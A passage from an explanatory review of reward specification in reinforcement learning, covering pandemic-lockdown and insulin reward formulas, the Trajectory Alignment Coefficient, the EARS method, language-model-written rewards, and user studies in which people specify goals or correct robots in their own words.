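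Plain language can even point to a different formula. The realistic text includes the aim of keeping the healthcare system from being overwhelmed, but the formula has no term for this. It penalises each critical case equally, whether the hospitals are empty or full. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco et al., 2020), which introduced the pandemic simulator, instead uses a reward that penalises critical cases only when they exceed hospital capacity, which was 10 places for 1,000 people in most of its experiments. In a community of that size, 0.2% and 0.4% are two and four patients, so neither policy in the table incurs a health penalty under that reward, and Stage 1 scores higher whatever the health weight is. A designer could defend this reward as a faithful reading of the realistic text.

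The privileged text reproduces its numbers accurately, but no policy maker chose them. The exponent of 1.5 and the weights of 0.1 and 0.02 already appear in the reward of Kompella and colleagues, who call their conversion of stages into reward arbitrary and write that for real decisions policy makers would use values that represent the true economic costs. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, then designed the two lockdown rewards that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use. This doesn't spoil the experiment, which only needs some fixed target. But a real official may not have any such number in mind, and would then have to work one out before writing it down.

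### The glucose reward

The insulin task has a similar gap, although words do better on some parts of it. While the patient is alive, one of the two rewards gives at each five-minute step

r = −10 × [3.5506 × (ln(b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]² − 10 × u

where b is blood glucose in mg/dL, ln is the natural logarithm and u is the insulin dose. If the patient dies, the reward is −10 trillion. The curve in brackets comes from medical research on glucose risk. It gives no penalty at about 139 mg/dL and rises on both sides, more steeply for low values. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, explain that its constants make 70 and 280 equally risky, at 25 points each. They also tried rewards based on time in the target range and on distance from a target value, and kept this one because it worked best and led to fewer dangerous lows.

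The privileged text reduces the whole curve to a "non-linear transformation" that penalises deviations from the target range. It gives the correct trade-off, one unit of squared risk for one unit of insulin, but does not give the range's limits or mention that lows are worse than highs. The realistic text describes the aim as a "healthy target range". Clinicians usually use 70–180 mg/dL, which *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) adopts as its objective. Someone who read the text that way would consider a reading of 75 acceptable and 250 bad, but the formula penalises 75 more (20.2) than 250 (17.6).

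Specialists do not agree on a single curve either. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) notes that glucose control has no predefined reward, and compares several that weigh lows against highs differently. *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests two standard risk functions, and the one used here penalises low glucose more heavily than the other. Both are non-linear transformations that penalise deviations from a target, so even a specialist could not tell from the privileged text which one to use.

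The realistic text handles the patient's death much better. Preventing it "outweighs everything else", and this needs no number. Even an impossible run with a glucose reading of 1 mg/dL at all 5,760 steps would cost only about 10.4 million points, before insulin. Any penalty well above that would put death last in the ranking, so a reader who chose 1 billion instead of 10 trillion would lose almost nothing. (Fox and colleagues had a technical reason for adding a penalty of this kind. Every step of their reward is negative, so without it the agent could do best by ending the run quickly, which happens when glucose reaches dangerous levels. A patient would hardly foresee that.)

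The rule for insulin, that the agent should prefer the strategy that uses less when two lead to similar glucose levels, also works reasonably well. The formula subtracts 10 points for each unit of insulin, and a patient at 180 mg/dL loses about 3.5 more points per step than one at 139. If a unit of insulin closes that gap, it recovers its 10 points in about three steps, or 15 minutes, so insulin is close to a tie-breaker in the formula too. Words can convey an absolute priority or a tie-breaker, but when two concerns have similar weight, the decision depends on the exact rate at which one trades against the other.

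The other insulin reward is measured in money, so a stakeholder could refer to prices instead of inventing weights. Under its realistic text, the agent should spend as little as possible while keeping the patient alive, counting the cost of insulin and of emergency care. A reader can look up these prices, as Pan and colleagues did when they put a unit of insulin at $0.32 and an emergency visit at $1,350. But the formula also needs to know how often low glucose leads to an emergency visit. It divides the cost of ten visits by the number of five-minute steps in a year and charges the result, about 13 cents, for each step below 70 mg/dL. A stakeholder could not find the factor of ten on a price list or infer it from the realistic text. The formula also assigns no cost to high glucose unless the patient dies, though someone reading about "avoided hospital fees" could reasonably expect one.

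### Wishes that a reward function cannot express

Everything missing from these texts can be expressed in a reward function, because it was taken from one. Some other wishes are easy to put into words but hard to express as a reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study the standard kind of reward, called Markov, which depends only on the current step and not on what happened earlier. They consider tasks defined by a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, and prove that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward can capture in some environments. One example is the instruction to always move in the same direction on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. Always going up, down, left or right is acceptable, but no Markov reward makes exactly these four policies the best.

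A smaller case, adapted from another of their examples, shows why. Suppose an official wants the north and south of a country to have the same rules, whether strict or open. The agent decides for the north and then for the south, and its state records only which region is next. In the north, it receives a reward of a for strict rules and b for open ones. In the south, it receives c for strict rules and d for open ones.

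- The acceptable plans earn a + c (both strict) and b + d (both open).
- The unacceptable plans earn a + d and b + c.

The total rewards of the two acceptable plans add up to a + b + c + d, and so do those of the two unacceptable plans. If both acceptable plans earn the highest possible total, M, the unacceptable plans together must earn 2M. Neither can earn more than M, so each earns exactly M. Any reward that makes both acceptable plans optimal therefore makes both unacceptable plans optimal too.

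The remedy is to record the rule chosen for the north in the agent's state, so that the reward can penalise a mismatch in the south. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that a Markov reward is enough exactly when a person's preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and one new axiom. Under the new axiom, placing the same step before two possible futures may shrink the difference in value between them by a fixed factor, but may not reverse their order. The official's wish breaks this axiom because the official prefers a strict rule in the south if the north's rule is strict, and an open rule if the north's is open.

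One wish of this type in the realistic lockdown text is that the agent should keep the same stage for long stretches and avoid going back and forth within a short period. The formula penalizes each one-stage change by 0.02 regardless of spacing, so four changes carry a total penalty of 0.08 whether they happen on four consecutive days or over six months. A reward could tell these cases apart only if the state included the number of days since the last change. An engineer could easily add that, but the official would not know it was missing.

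Absolute limits are another case. In the realistic text for the cost-based insulin reward, survival is a hard constraint "regardless of cost", but a sum of rewards always implies some exchange rate between risk and money. If death scores −10 trillion and costs are in dollars, saving $100 outweighs any added risk of death below one in 100 billion. Nobody would object to that rate, so a large enough penalty is a good substitute for the constraint here. But Bowling and colleagues show that a strict constraint can violate two of the standard axioms, so in general no single reward reproduces it exactly.

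It is unclear how often people want something that Markov rewards cannot express. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly every setting Markov rewards could express only some of the sets. The share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But people do not choose what they want at random. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three kinds of task selected as especially interesting, including tasks with several objectives and tasks where the person cares about risk as well as the average result. It finds that Markov rewards cannot express many of these tasks.

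None of this can explain failures in the experiments of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, which define the true intent as a reward function. If a model given one of their texts writes a poor reward, the text was inadequate or the model misread it.

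## Does a more detailed description give a better reward function?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found almost no difference in quality between the reward functions a language model wrote from the privileged text and those it wrote from the realistic text, even though only the privileged text gives the exchange rates between health, freedom and stability. In the same experiment, how the model turned the text into a reward sometimes mattered a great deal. Both results rest on a measure that scores a reward function without training an agent on it.

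### Comparing two rankings

The measure is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. It compares a person's ranking of some trajectories with the order of those trajectories' returns under a reward function.

In the paper's example, a car can complete a safe drive, stay parked, crash, or take a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash. Suppose the reward function gives a safe drive 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. The gamble is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward function ranks it above parking. Most people would rather leave the car parked than accept a 10% chance of a crash, though they would agree with the rest of the ranking.

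Four items form six pairs. The person and the reward function agree on five and disagree on one, so

TAC = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67

A score of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 agreement on only half the pairs. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in agreement is (1 + TAC) / 2, which is 83% here. The full formula also covers ties:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in agreement, Q the number in disagreement, X the number tied only under the reward function and Y the number tied only in the person's ranking. If the penalty for a crash were 90 points, the gamble would be worth 0 and tie with parking. TAC would then be 5 / √(6 × 5), or about 0.91. With any larger penalty, the two orders match and TAC is 1.

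TAC depends only on the order of the trajectories, so doubling every weight leaves it unchanged. The paper proves that, if the trajectories start in the same state, TAC is also unchanged by one kind of training aid, a bonus that is added when the agent reaches a promising state and subtracted when it leaves. TAC does depend on which trajectories people rank. If every car in the sample drives on an empty road, the score cannot reveal a fault that appears only in traffic. The paper recommends trajectories that differ clearly in behaviour. In its small test task, scores from a well-chosen set of 12 correlated highly with those from 1,200.

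That task was Hungry Thirsty, the grid in which many experts had written faulty rewards. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made reward functions on behalf of a "domain expert" whose ranking of 12 trajectories they could study. No real expert took part, and the researchers computed the ranking from the task's own success measure. With only the reward functions and the ranking, the practitioners picked the function that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they saw each function's TAC, and to 95% when they also saw a chart of the two rankings. Their rating of the mental workload, on a seven-point scale, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with TAC and to 1.83 with both TAC and the chart. They also took about half as long with TAC but no chart, though this difference was not statistically significant and leaves out the time a real expert would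 need to rank the trajectories.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners a harder task. They had to choose all eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft should land between two flags. Participants saw 15 pairs of video clips for which one of the researchers had picked the better landing. Everyone could check the returns their weights gave to each clip, and six participants also saw the TAC. Agents trained on the final weights reached the landing pad in 63% of test runs when the weights came from the TAC group and in 20% when they came from the other five participants.

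The standard error on the 20% was also 20 percentage points, which with five people implies that one person's weights worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. These specialists had the right features and examples of the preferred behaviour, but most still failed to find usable weights without a score to guide them. Participants with the score changed their weights 44 times on average, so the work was not quick for them either.

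Muslimani and colleagues then trained reward models to maximise a smoothed version of TAC. This version limits the penalty for a badly misjudged pair, whereas the penalty in the usual Bradley-Terry training keeps growing with the size of the mistake. A few wrong labels therefore have less effect on the learned weights. The smoothed version matched or outperformed Bradley-Terry training on three standard simulated tasks.

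### How EARS gets weights out of a text

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), which builds a reward function without running the agent or the simulator. Like Shi and Knox's framework, it first chooses what to measure and then uses preference labels to weight each measurement.

In the first stage, two copies of a language model hold a scripted conversation, one as stakeholder and the other as facilitator. They receive a short task description, the Python code that defines what the agent can observe and, optionally, the stakeholder's text. They list objectives that people might have, discard any that the observations cannot measure, and write a Python function for each of the rest. For the lockdown task, the features might be the critically ill fraction, the lockdown stage and hospital capacity.

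The models also estimate the range of each feature's total over a whole run. A feature that lies between 0 and 1 on each of 192 days has a total between 0 and 192. The total for a one-off event, such as a patient's death, stays between 0 and 1.

In the second stage, EARS generates trajectories by drawing a total for each feature at random from its range. These trajectories contain no states or actions, and some may be impossible, such as a pandemic with no restrictions and no critical cases. EARS forms pairs that differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to judge, and searches for the pair whose label would be most informative.

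A small case shows how it chooses. Suppose there are two features, critical cases and lockdown, each with a total from 0 to 10. Both count against a run, with weights a and b that add up to 1. Run A has 2 for critical cases and 8 for lockdown, and run B has 6 and 2. The difference in their returns is

−(2a + 8b) + (6a + 2b) = 4a − 6b = 10a − 6

This lies between −6 and 4, depending on a. Some possible weights favour A and others favour B, so the pair is contested. Its uncertainty score is 10, the width of that range. If the labeller prefers A, then a must be above 0.6.

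Some pairs are no longer worth asking about. If one run has totals of 2 and 5 and another has 6 and 2, the difference is 7a − 3, which is positive for every remaining value of a, so EARS gives the pair a score of zero. If one run has totals of 4 and 9 and another has 6 and 1, the difference is 10a − 8, which can still be positive or negative, so that pair is still worth asking about.

With many features, a linear program finds weights that satisfy all the labels at once, assuming the labels contain no mistakes. For noisy labels, EARS instead keeps ten reward models, selects for labeling the pair on which their predictions vary most, and fits the final weights with the Bradley-Terry formula.

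In these experiments, the labeller was either the hidden reward function or Gemini 3, a language model given one of the two descriptions in its prompt, though a person can also do the labelling. Gemini judged each pair three times, and the majority judgment became the label. Gemini still has to guess any exchange rate that the description leaves open, but it does so by making many concrete comparisons instead of choosing a few numbers at once.

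### Results from the two texts

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on the lockdown, insulin and motorway simulators, using the two reward functions that Pan and colleagues had designed for each. They compared it with direct prompting, in which Gemini 3 received the task description, the observation code and sometimes a description of the aims, and wrote the reward function without trying it out. They ran each method three times from scratch and computed TAC on 500 trajectories saved at various points while an agent trained on the hidden reward. The table gives results for five of the six reward functions, with standard errors.

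| Hidden reward | Direct prompting: realistic / privileged text | EARS: realistic / privileged text |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown, without the penalty for early tightening | 0.68 ± 0.06 / 0.58 ± 0.19 | 0.74 ± 0.02 / 0.71 ± 0.07 |
| Insulin, based on health | 0.27 ± 0.29 / 0.21 ± 0.17 | 0.85 ± 0.10 / 0.84 ± 0.00 |
| Insulin, based on cost | 0.79 ± 0.14 / 0.84 ± 0.12 | 0.89 ± 0.04 / 0.95 ± 0.00 |
| Motorway, speed with safe gaps and comfort | 0.27 ± 0.04 / 0.17 ± 0.01 | About 0 / 0.20 ± 0.20 |
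| Motorway, speed only | 0.94 ± 0.01 / 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.95 ± 0.02 / 0.97 ± 0.03 |

With direct prompting, the privileged text gave a lower score on three of these rewards and a higher one on two, and the average fell from 0.59 to 0.56. The clearest gain was on the motorway reward, which is just the average speed of all vehicles. The privileged text for this reward contains the whole formula in words, and Gemini reproduced it.

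The plain lockdown reward's score of 0.58 is more puzzling, because its privileged text gives the correct rates for all three terms and omits only the exponent on the stage. A reward function that used those rates and treated the stage term as linear should rank most runs correctly. So at least some of Gemini's drafts probably failed to use rates that were in the prompt.

On the more complex motorway reward, the privileged text gives the weights but leaves out the target speed, the minimum gap of one second and the limit on acceleration. The weights set how much a violation counts, but they are of little use without the thresholds that define a violation. This may be why neither method scored above 0.3 on this reward.

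Some description was still much better than none when the aim was hard to guess. For the cost-based insulin reward, direct prompting scored no higher than 0.2 without a description, compared with 0.79 with the realistic one. A prompt that only asks for a patient to be given insulin provides little indication that the reward should minimise cost. The aim of the health-based reward is obvious, and the score without a description was 0.16, close to the scores with one.

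EARS helped most on that same health-based reward, raising the score from 0.27 to 0.85 with the realistic text and from 0.21 to 0.84 with the privileged text. With the realistic text, agreement on pairs rose from about 63% to 92%. In the other rows, its advantage was at most 0.13 and usually within the errors, and it did worse than direct prompting on the complex motorway reward with the realistic text. The evidence that the method matters more than the text is therefore strong for the health-based reward but weak for the others in the table.

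The large gain may come from how the reward handles the patient's death, though the experiment did not test this. Suppose a directly written reward function subtracts 1 point for each step with imperfect glucose and 1,000 points for death. A patient who survives all 5,760 steps with imperfect glucose scores −5,760, while one who dies halfway scores −2,880 − 1,000 = −3,880, so dying earns the higher score. The experts in the study by Booth and colleagues made this kind of mistake because they judged the penalty against a single step, where it looks enormous, instead of a whole run. In EARS, the labeller compares totals for whole runs, and both texts put survival first.

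Direct prompting failed with either text on the sixth reward, for lockdowns with the extra penalty for early tightening. EARS scored 0.32 from the privileged text and 0.73 when given 2,000 noisy labels from the hidden reward, so the method could represent most of this reward, but the text did not convey it. A likely reason is that the privileged text describes the early-tightening penalty using an unexplained "political penalty factor".

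With those labels from the hidden reward, EARS also reached 0.94 on the plain lockdown reward, compared with 0.74 and 0.71 with the texts. On the insulin rewards, the hidden reward's labels did worse, giving 0.74 and 0.71, while Gemini with the realistic text gave 0.85 and 0.89. A text cannot contain more information about the hidden reward than the reward itself, so the text's better results on insulin must have another explanation.

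One possible explanation is the noise that the researchers added to the hidden reward's labels. Another is the substitute they had to fit to score feature totals, because an imagined trajectory has no states for the hidden reward to score. They fitted the substitute on the same 500 trajectories they later used for testing, which should have raised these scores.

The choice of features also mattered. When EARS skipped the conversation and sampled from the raw observations, its scores with the hidden reward's labels fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07 on the two insulin rewards, and from 0.94 to about zero on the plain lockdown reward. The lockdown simulator has 312 observed quantities, most of them irrelevant to any aim, so EARS asked about pairs that differed in ways nobody cared about. Stakeholders who write a text seldom think about choosing features, and the realistic template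 does not mention it.

### How much the comparison can bear

With only three runs per score, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from detail. For the health-based insulin reward, the drop from 0.27 to 0.21 has a standard error of about 0.34 if the two sets of runs are independent, so the extra detail could plausibly have raised the score by half a point or lowered it by as much. The claim that detail made no difference is too strong, although the lack of a consistent gain across five rewards is evidence against a large benefit.

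A standard error of 0.29 over three runs means that the scores of individual drafts had a standard deviation of about 0.5. On this reward, the score depended far more on which draft Gemini happened to produce than on which of the two texts it received.

EARS also queried the model more than direct prompting did. If it labels 1,000 pairs, it makes 3,000 queries for the labels alone, while direct prompting uses a single answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge how many queries EARS needs. A fairer comparison would use direct prompting to generate many draft reward functions and combine their rankings, which might reduce the effect of one unlucky draft. It would not help if most drafts shared a fault, such as too small a penalty for death.

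The privileged and realistic texts differ in more than detail. They came from different prompts and have different layouts. For the health-based insulin reward, only the realistic text explains that large departures from the target deserve much heavier penalties than small ones. A cleaner test would start from one text and add the weights, the thresholds and the shape of each curve one at a time.

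Gemini 3 may also have seen the reward functions in training, since Pan and colleagues published them in 2022 and the simulators are older. The model scored low without a description of the health-based insulin reward, which suggests that it did not simply recall the formula from the task's name. But a hint in a description could have prompted it to recall part of a formula. If so, the realistic text would look more adequate than it would for a new task, and the gap between the texts would look too small.

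The most important limitation is that TAC gives no special weight to the top of the ranking, even though an agent is trained to find the trajectories with the highest return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train agents on the reward functions, because training in these simulators takes a lot of computation and finding a truly optimal policy is infeasible. They also argue that TAC is the more direct measure, since it checks the ranking of all trajectories instead of only the best ones.

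Suppose a stakeholder ranks four runs A, B, C, D, from best to worst. A reward function that ranks them B, A, C, D has a TAC of 0.67 but puts the wrong run first, while one that ranks them A, D, C, B puts the right run first but has a TAC of 0. TAC also counts every swapped pair equally, whether the two runs differ by one day of lockdown or by a patient's life.

The 500 test trajectories also all come from agents that were learning from the correct reward, so they may never include behaviour that a new agent would discover only under a faulty one. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes a related failure. An agent that trains while the reward model is still being learned can behave well, but a new agent trained on the finished reward model may not. The Lunar Lander study is more encouraging because people who worked with TAC produced better agents. But they were adjusting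 eight weights on features that the researchers had chosen, which leaves fewer ways to go wrong than having a language model write reward code from scratch.

### Richer prompts and trained agents

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents on rewards written by language models and varied what the prompts contained. Their main tasks are small grid worlds in which an agent may have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The built-in reward comes only at the end, so an untrained agent can wander for a long time without receiving any reward. The language model writes extra rewards for progress along the way. The aim is not in dispute, and the researchers can count how often the agent succeeds.

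They identified two common faults in the first drafts. In one, which they call reward flooding, small bonuses add up to more than the goal is worth. For example, an agent that earned 0.2 points for every step it held the key would collect 20 points in 100 steps without opening the door. In the other, the model misinterprets a variable or an action in the program.

On one of the key-and-door tasks, success rates for reward functions written from the same prompt had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points. This is close to the maximum possible, so most of the reward functions must have worked either nearly always or hardly ever. Training repeatedly on the same reward function gave a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues estimate that differences between reward functions accounted for 96% of the variation on this task, with an interval from 66% to 100%. In simulated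 running and hopping tasks, more of the variation came from training.

One remedy is to train an agent briefly, check for signs of the known faults, and have the model revise its code. On a corridor task, the success rate rose from 31.2% for a single draft to 86.7% after revision. Part of this gain came from additional text in the revision prompt rather than from feedback on the draft. The prompt listed typical faults, and giving the model that list without diagnosing its draft recovered much of the improvement. When the model received the training results without any account of the faults, performance fell sharply.

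The researchers then provided the same full explanation of the actions and observations, and the same warnings about faults, for both the single draft and the revised one. They compared the two on two tasks with three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Revision helped in some cases, but none of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A procedure that used four model calls and the same training budget to try several reward functions, instead of repairing one, was also competitive.

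Extra text did not always help. In the standard setup, the reward function received a short sentence about what had just happened in the grid, along with exact data such as the agent's position and what it was carrying. Removing these sentences made no difference on one task and improved results on another.

In these experiments, the text that did help explained how reward functions go wrong and what each variable means. An engineer could supply both explanations, since neither concerns what a stakeholder wants. The privileged texts instead give exchange rates, which help only if the model codes them correctly and has the thresholds and scales they apply to.

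## What happens when real people write the specification?

Language models wrote both the privileged and the realistic texts that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared, so nobody knows how close either comes to what a stakeholder would write. Other studies had people from outside the research team do very different tasks, from filling in a table of numbers to talking to a simulated car, and the results depend heavily on the task.

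### Goal lists and reward tables

Rani and colleagues asked people to specify a whole task, and compared two ways of doing it. They recruited 15 people for the main test through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Ten had never taken a course in AI. The three small tasks involved a robot delivering a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car transporting a passenger without running out of battery.

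Each participant watched a video of the behaviour the agent should produce and then specified it twice, once as a goal and once as a reward, without writing any prose. For the goal, they listed the facts that should be true at the end, such as the suitcase being at its destination. For the reward, they filled in a table with six or seven facts along one side and four or five actions along the other. For example, a 50 in the cell for "the robot is holding the suitcase" and "exit the task" gives the agent 50 points if it ends the task while holding the suitcase.

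The researchers compared each goal list with the correct list. For each reward table, they used an algorithm to compute the best behaviour under the participant's numbers, then checked whether that behaviour matched the video. Of the 45 answers of each kind, 21 reward tables (47%) and 8 goal lists (18%) were correct, although Rani and colleagues had expected the goal lists to be correct more often.

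Most of the wrong goal lists contained too much. Participants often included facts that were true only for part of the video. The robot holds the suitcase on the way but puts it down at the end, so a goal that includes holding it is impossible to reach. About three-quarters of the 37 wrong lists added incorrect facts. The paper gives the share that left facts out as 0.027%, which makes sense only as a fraction and would then mean one list. (A label in its results table describes all the wrong goals as incomplete, which contradicts the text.)

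An extra entry in a reward table often does no harm. Suppose a participant gives 50 points for ending the task with the suitcase delivered and 5 points for putting it down. The agent has to put it down anyway, so the best behaviour stays the same. But if the agent could pick the suitcase up again, it could collect the 5 points repeatedly. Rani and colleagues used tasks without loops or randomness, which removes one of the main ways a reward goes wrong.

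The scoring also slightly favoured rewards. Four of the 21 correct tables made some other behaviour just as good as the one in the video. Under the paper's formal definition, even a table of zeros is correct, because every behaviour then ties for best. But a goal list with a missing fact counted as wrong. Without those four tables, the score for rewards would be 38%, still about twice the score for goals.

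Two follow-ups found little or no gap between the methods. In the first, five people saw videos that marked each fact when it stopped being true, and got 11 of 15 goal lists and 10 of 15 reward tables right. In the second, 15 people did only the suitcase task and scored only facts, not actions. They got 10 of 15 right with each method. The original advantage of rewards seems to have come from the set-up. The original videos made it easy to mistake a temporary fact for a goal, and the table of actions let people think through the task step by step. The follow-ups were too small to rule out a modest difference in either direction.

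People overspecified much more often than they underspecified. In the main test, 16 of the 21 correct reward tables had more entries than necessary, and in the follow-ups every correct answer of either kind contained something unnecessary. This is encouraging, since missing detail can lead to unexpected behaviour. But the participants could see every fact and action, and they had just been shown the right answer. A stakeholder writing prose from scratch has to think of each concern unaided, and may well underspecify instead.

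Participants still preferred goals. In the main test, 87% found them easier to specify, and a goal list took an average of 82 seconds, compared with 149 for a reward table. Participants also rated their own performance higher with goals, at 14.2 out of 20 against 10.2 with rewards, if higher numbers mean success, as the other answers suggest. Yet they specified goals correctly less than half as often as rewards. People's confidence in a specification may therefore be a poor guide to whether it is correct.

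Another 15 people did the reverse task. They read a correct goal list or reward table and chose which of three videos matched it. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards. So people may be able to check a small reward table someone else has written, even if they would struggle to write one.

### Requests in people's own words

In *ROSETTA*, Srivastava, Wang and colleagues let people make requests in any words they liked, without the limits a table imposes. They hired freelancers through the website Upwork to watch a simulated robot arm move objects such as balls, cubes and fruit, and to say what it should do next. One person asked for "a quarter-turn", and another wanted the robot to slow down because it was stressful to watch. Unlike the people who gave feedback in the Text2Reward experiments, these freelancers were outsiders and could change the task completely.

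ROSETTA first has a language model rewrite each request so that it makes sense by itself. For example, one person asked for the robot to start further back, then said "no, get it to the center". The model turned this into a statement that the robot had failed to push the ball to the centre of the target, and should do so while still starting further back. The model then divides the request into stages, and a second model writes the reward code. After training, the person picks a favourite from videos of several policies, rates it and makes another request. The researchers collected 116 requests in 35 sequences of two to four.

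These were people's own wishes, so there was no ground-truth reward for comparison, and satisfaction was the main measure. People were more satisfied than they had been with the previous video after 86% of the requests overall, and after at least 80% in each of the four rounds. Improvement is a weak test, particularly when someone has just chosen the best of several policies, but the average satisfaction score was also fairly high, at 79%.

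Eureka and Text2Reward did about as well as ROSETTA when people only corrected how the robot did a task, and worse when people changed what they wanted. Each system got one attempt per request, which suited ROSETTA because Eureka and Text2Reward were built to improve their results on a fixed task over several rounds.

Srivastava and colleagues also measured how often each policy succeeded according to the generated code. The person's favourite policy had the highest success rate in only 66% of cases. One person asked the robot to push a ball on the table next to a bin instead of picking it up. The most successful policies picked up the ball and placed it in the right spot, but the person preferred a policy that pushed the ball gently and never got it there. Pushing mattered more to this person than where the ball ended up, but the request did not make that clear.

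The reward did encourage the robot to keep its gripper closed, but the bonus for success outweighed the penalty for opening it. If the robot earned 10 points for success and lost 1 for opening its gripper, for example, it would score 9 for lifting the ball and 0 for a failed push. So the reward included both concerns but with the wrong weights. The same mistake is possible with the realistic lockdown text.

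The success rate could even be high when the system had ignored a request. When the researchers removed the rewriting step, the satisfaction score for requests that depended on context fell from 80% to 68%. The later steps often returned the previous reward almost unchanged when the phrasing was unusual. The robot could already do well on that reward, so its success rate stayed high.

### Corrections towards a known target

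Researchers cannot tell from participants' satisfaction how far a learned reward is from the right one. To measure that, they have to choose the right behaviour in advance and ask participants to teach it. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *QuickLAP* with 15 non-experts at the steering wheel of a simulated car. Each person watched the desired driving, corrected the car by steering and speaking, and then saw what it had learned.

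The car's reward is a weighted sum of features such as its distance from traffic cones, puddles and other cars. Steering alone is ambiguous, because a driver who swerves away from a cone may also leave the lane or get closer to a puddle. QuickLAP uses the driver's words to work out which of these changes was intended. One language model picks out the features that the words concern. A second proposes a change to each weight and estimates how clearly the words support it. For each feature, the system then computes

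change in weight = (v × d + m) / (p × v + 1)

where d is the change in the feature caused by the steering, m is the change in weight proposed by the language model, v is the uncertainty about the words, and p is the resistance of the current weight to change. Features that the words do not concern get a high p, so their weights hardly move.

Suppose that p = 1, d = 0.4 and m = 2. If the driver says "Stay away from the cones", the uncertainty might be 0.1, and the weight changes by 2.04 / 1.1, or about 1.85, which is close to the 2 that the language model proposed. If the driver only says "Stay away!", the uncertainty might be 9, and the weight changes by 5.6 / 10, or 0.56, which is close to the 0.4 that steering alone would produce.

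Before the study with people, Abi Nader and colleagues tested the system with scripted sentences. In the hardest driving scenario, a version that updated the weights from words alone had an error of 0.202, about the same as the full system's 0.206. The two versions also performed similarly for 12 expert users who corrected a robot arm. For the 15 non-experts, however, the words-only version had a significantly larger error than the full system (p = 0.015), as did the version based on steering (p = 0.040).

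Abi Nader and colleagues attribute this to how people talked. The scripted sentences directly matched features of the reward, such as the distance to a cone. Participants said things like "move to the right lane", which does not match any single feature. One participant told the car to stay away from an obstacle while accidentally steering towards it. Even the version based on words relied partly on the physical correction, because the language model's prompt described the correction's effect. Removing that description made the results worse in simulation.

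The realistic texts of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues resemble the scripted sentences because the model that wrote them had a summary of the reward function. If officials and patients talk more like the drivers in this study, the results from those texts are too optimistic. The comparison is loose, since a driver has a second or two to speak, while an official could spend a week on a document.

Participants ranked the combined system above both alternatives and found it more understandable than the version based on steering. They did not find it significantly easier to use, perhaps because they had to steer and speak in every version.

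*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, a system that uses typed corrections to change the list of features in a robot's reward. If someone types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add the distance to the laptop as a feature, broaden it to cover all electronic devices, and remove an irrelevant feature such as the distance to a bowl. The feature weights come from demonstrations of the right behaviour.

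Twelve people from a university pool, five of whom had little or no experience with robots, tested FLEX in person. A screen showed them the robot's current path beside a better one, and they typed a correction to make the current path more like the better one. The researchers had chosen the underlying preference in advance, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. Each person gave five successive corrections to each of three systems. They rated FLEX significantly higher for understanding their intent than a system that could only add features (p = 0.006) or one that could only remove them (p = 0.031). Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly.

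The researchers also combined the typed corrections with demonstrations experts had recorded on a real robot arm. By the end of each sequence, FLEX had learned the intended reward, while the other systems got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. So ordinary typed sentences were enough to identify what mattered in these tasks. But almost everyone shares the preferences tested, and the researchers acknowledge that the language model's common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive wishes. Someone who wants the coffee close to the laptop because they are about to drink it would be a harder test.

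### How much is "further away"?

FLEX is designed to ignore anything a correction implies about weights. For example, when a person says "Stay even further away from the laptop", the distance to the laptop is already a feature, and "even further" has no effect. Information about weights has to come from demonstrations, so a stakeholder who can only type still depends on someone who can show the robot what to do.

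Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, use a language model to choose the weights. In their example, a robot in a supermarket is asked to keep clear of a person's path. One model turns such a request into a written rule, which may apply only in a certain kind of room, in dim light or when people are present. A second model takes the rules that fit the current scene and gives each objective, such as speed, efficiency or distance from people, a weight between 0 and 1. The robot's policy has already been trained for many combinations of weights, so new weights change its behaviour immediately.

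Sethuraman and colleagues report that the system reliably captures what users intend, based on tests of its parts, a user study and trials with real robots. The requirements to reach the goal and avoid collisions apply to every request, which limits the damage a misunderstood one can do. Users can also read and edit the stored rules.

But the rules do not contain the weights. "Keep further away from people" could mean a weight of 0.6 or 0.9, and the choice may determine whether the robot takes a short detour or a long one. Sethuraman and colleagues use a language model to set the weights because people find such numbers hard to specify and interpret. A user who agrees with the rule has therefore not approved the trade-off the robot will make.

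### People as judges

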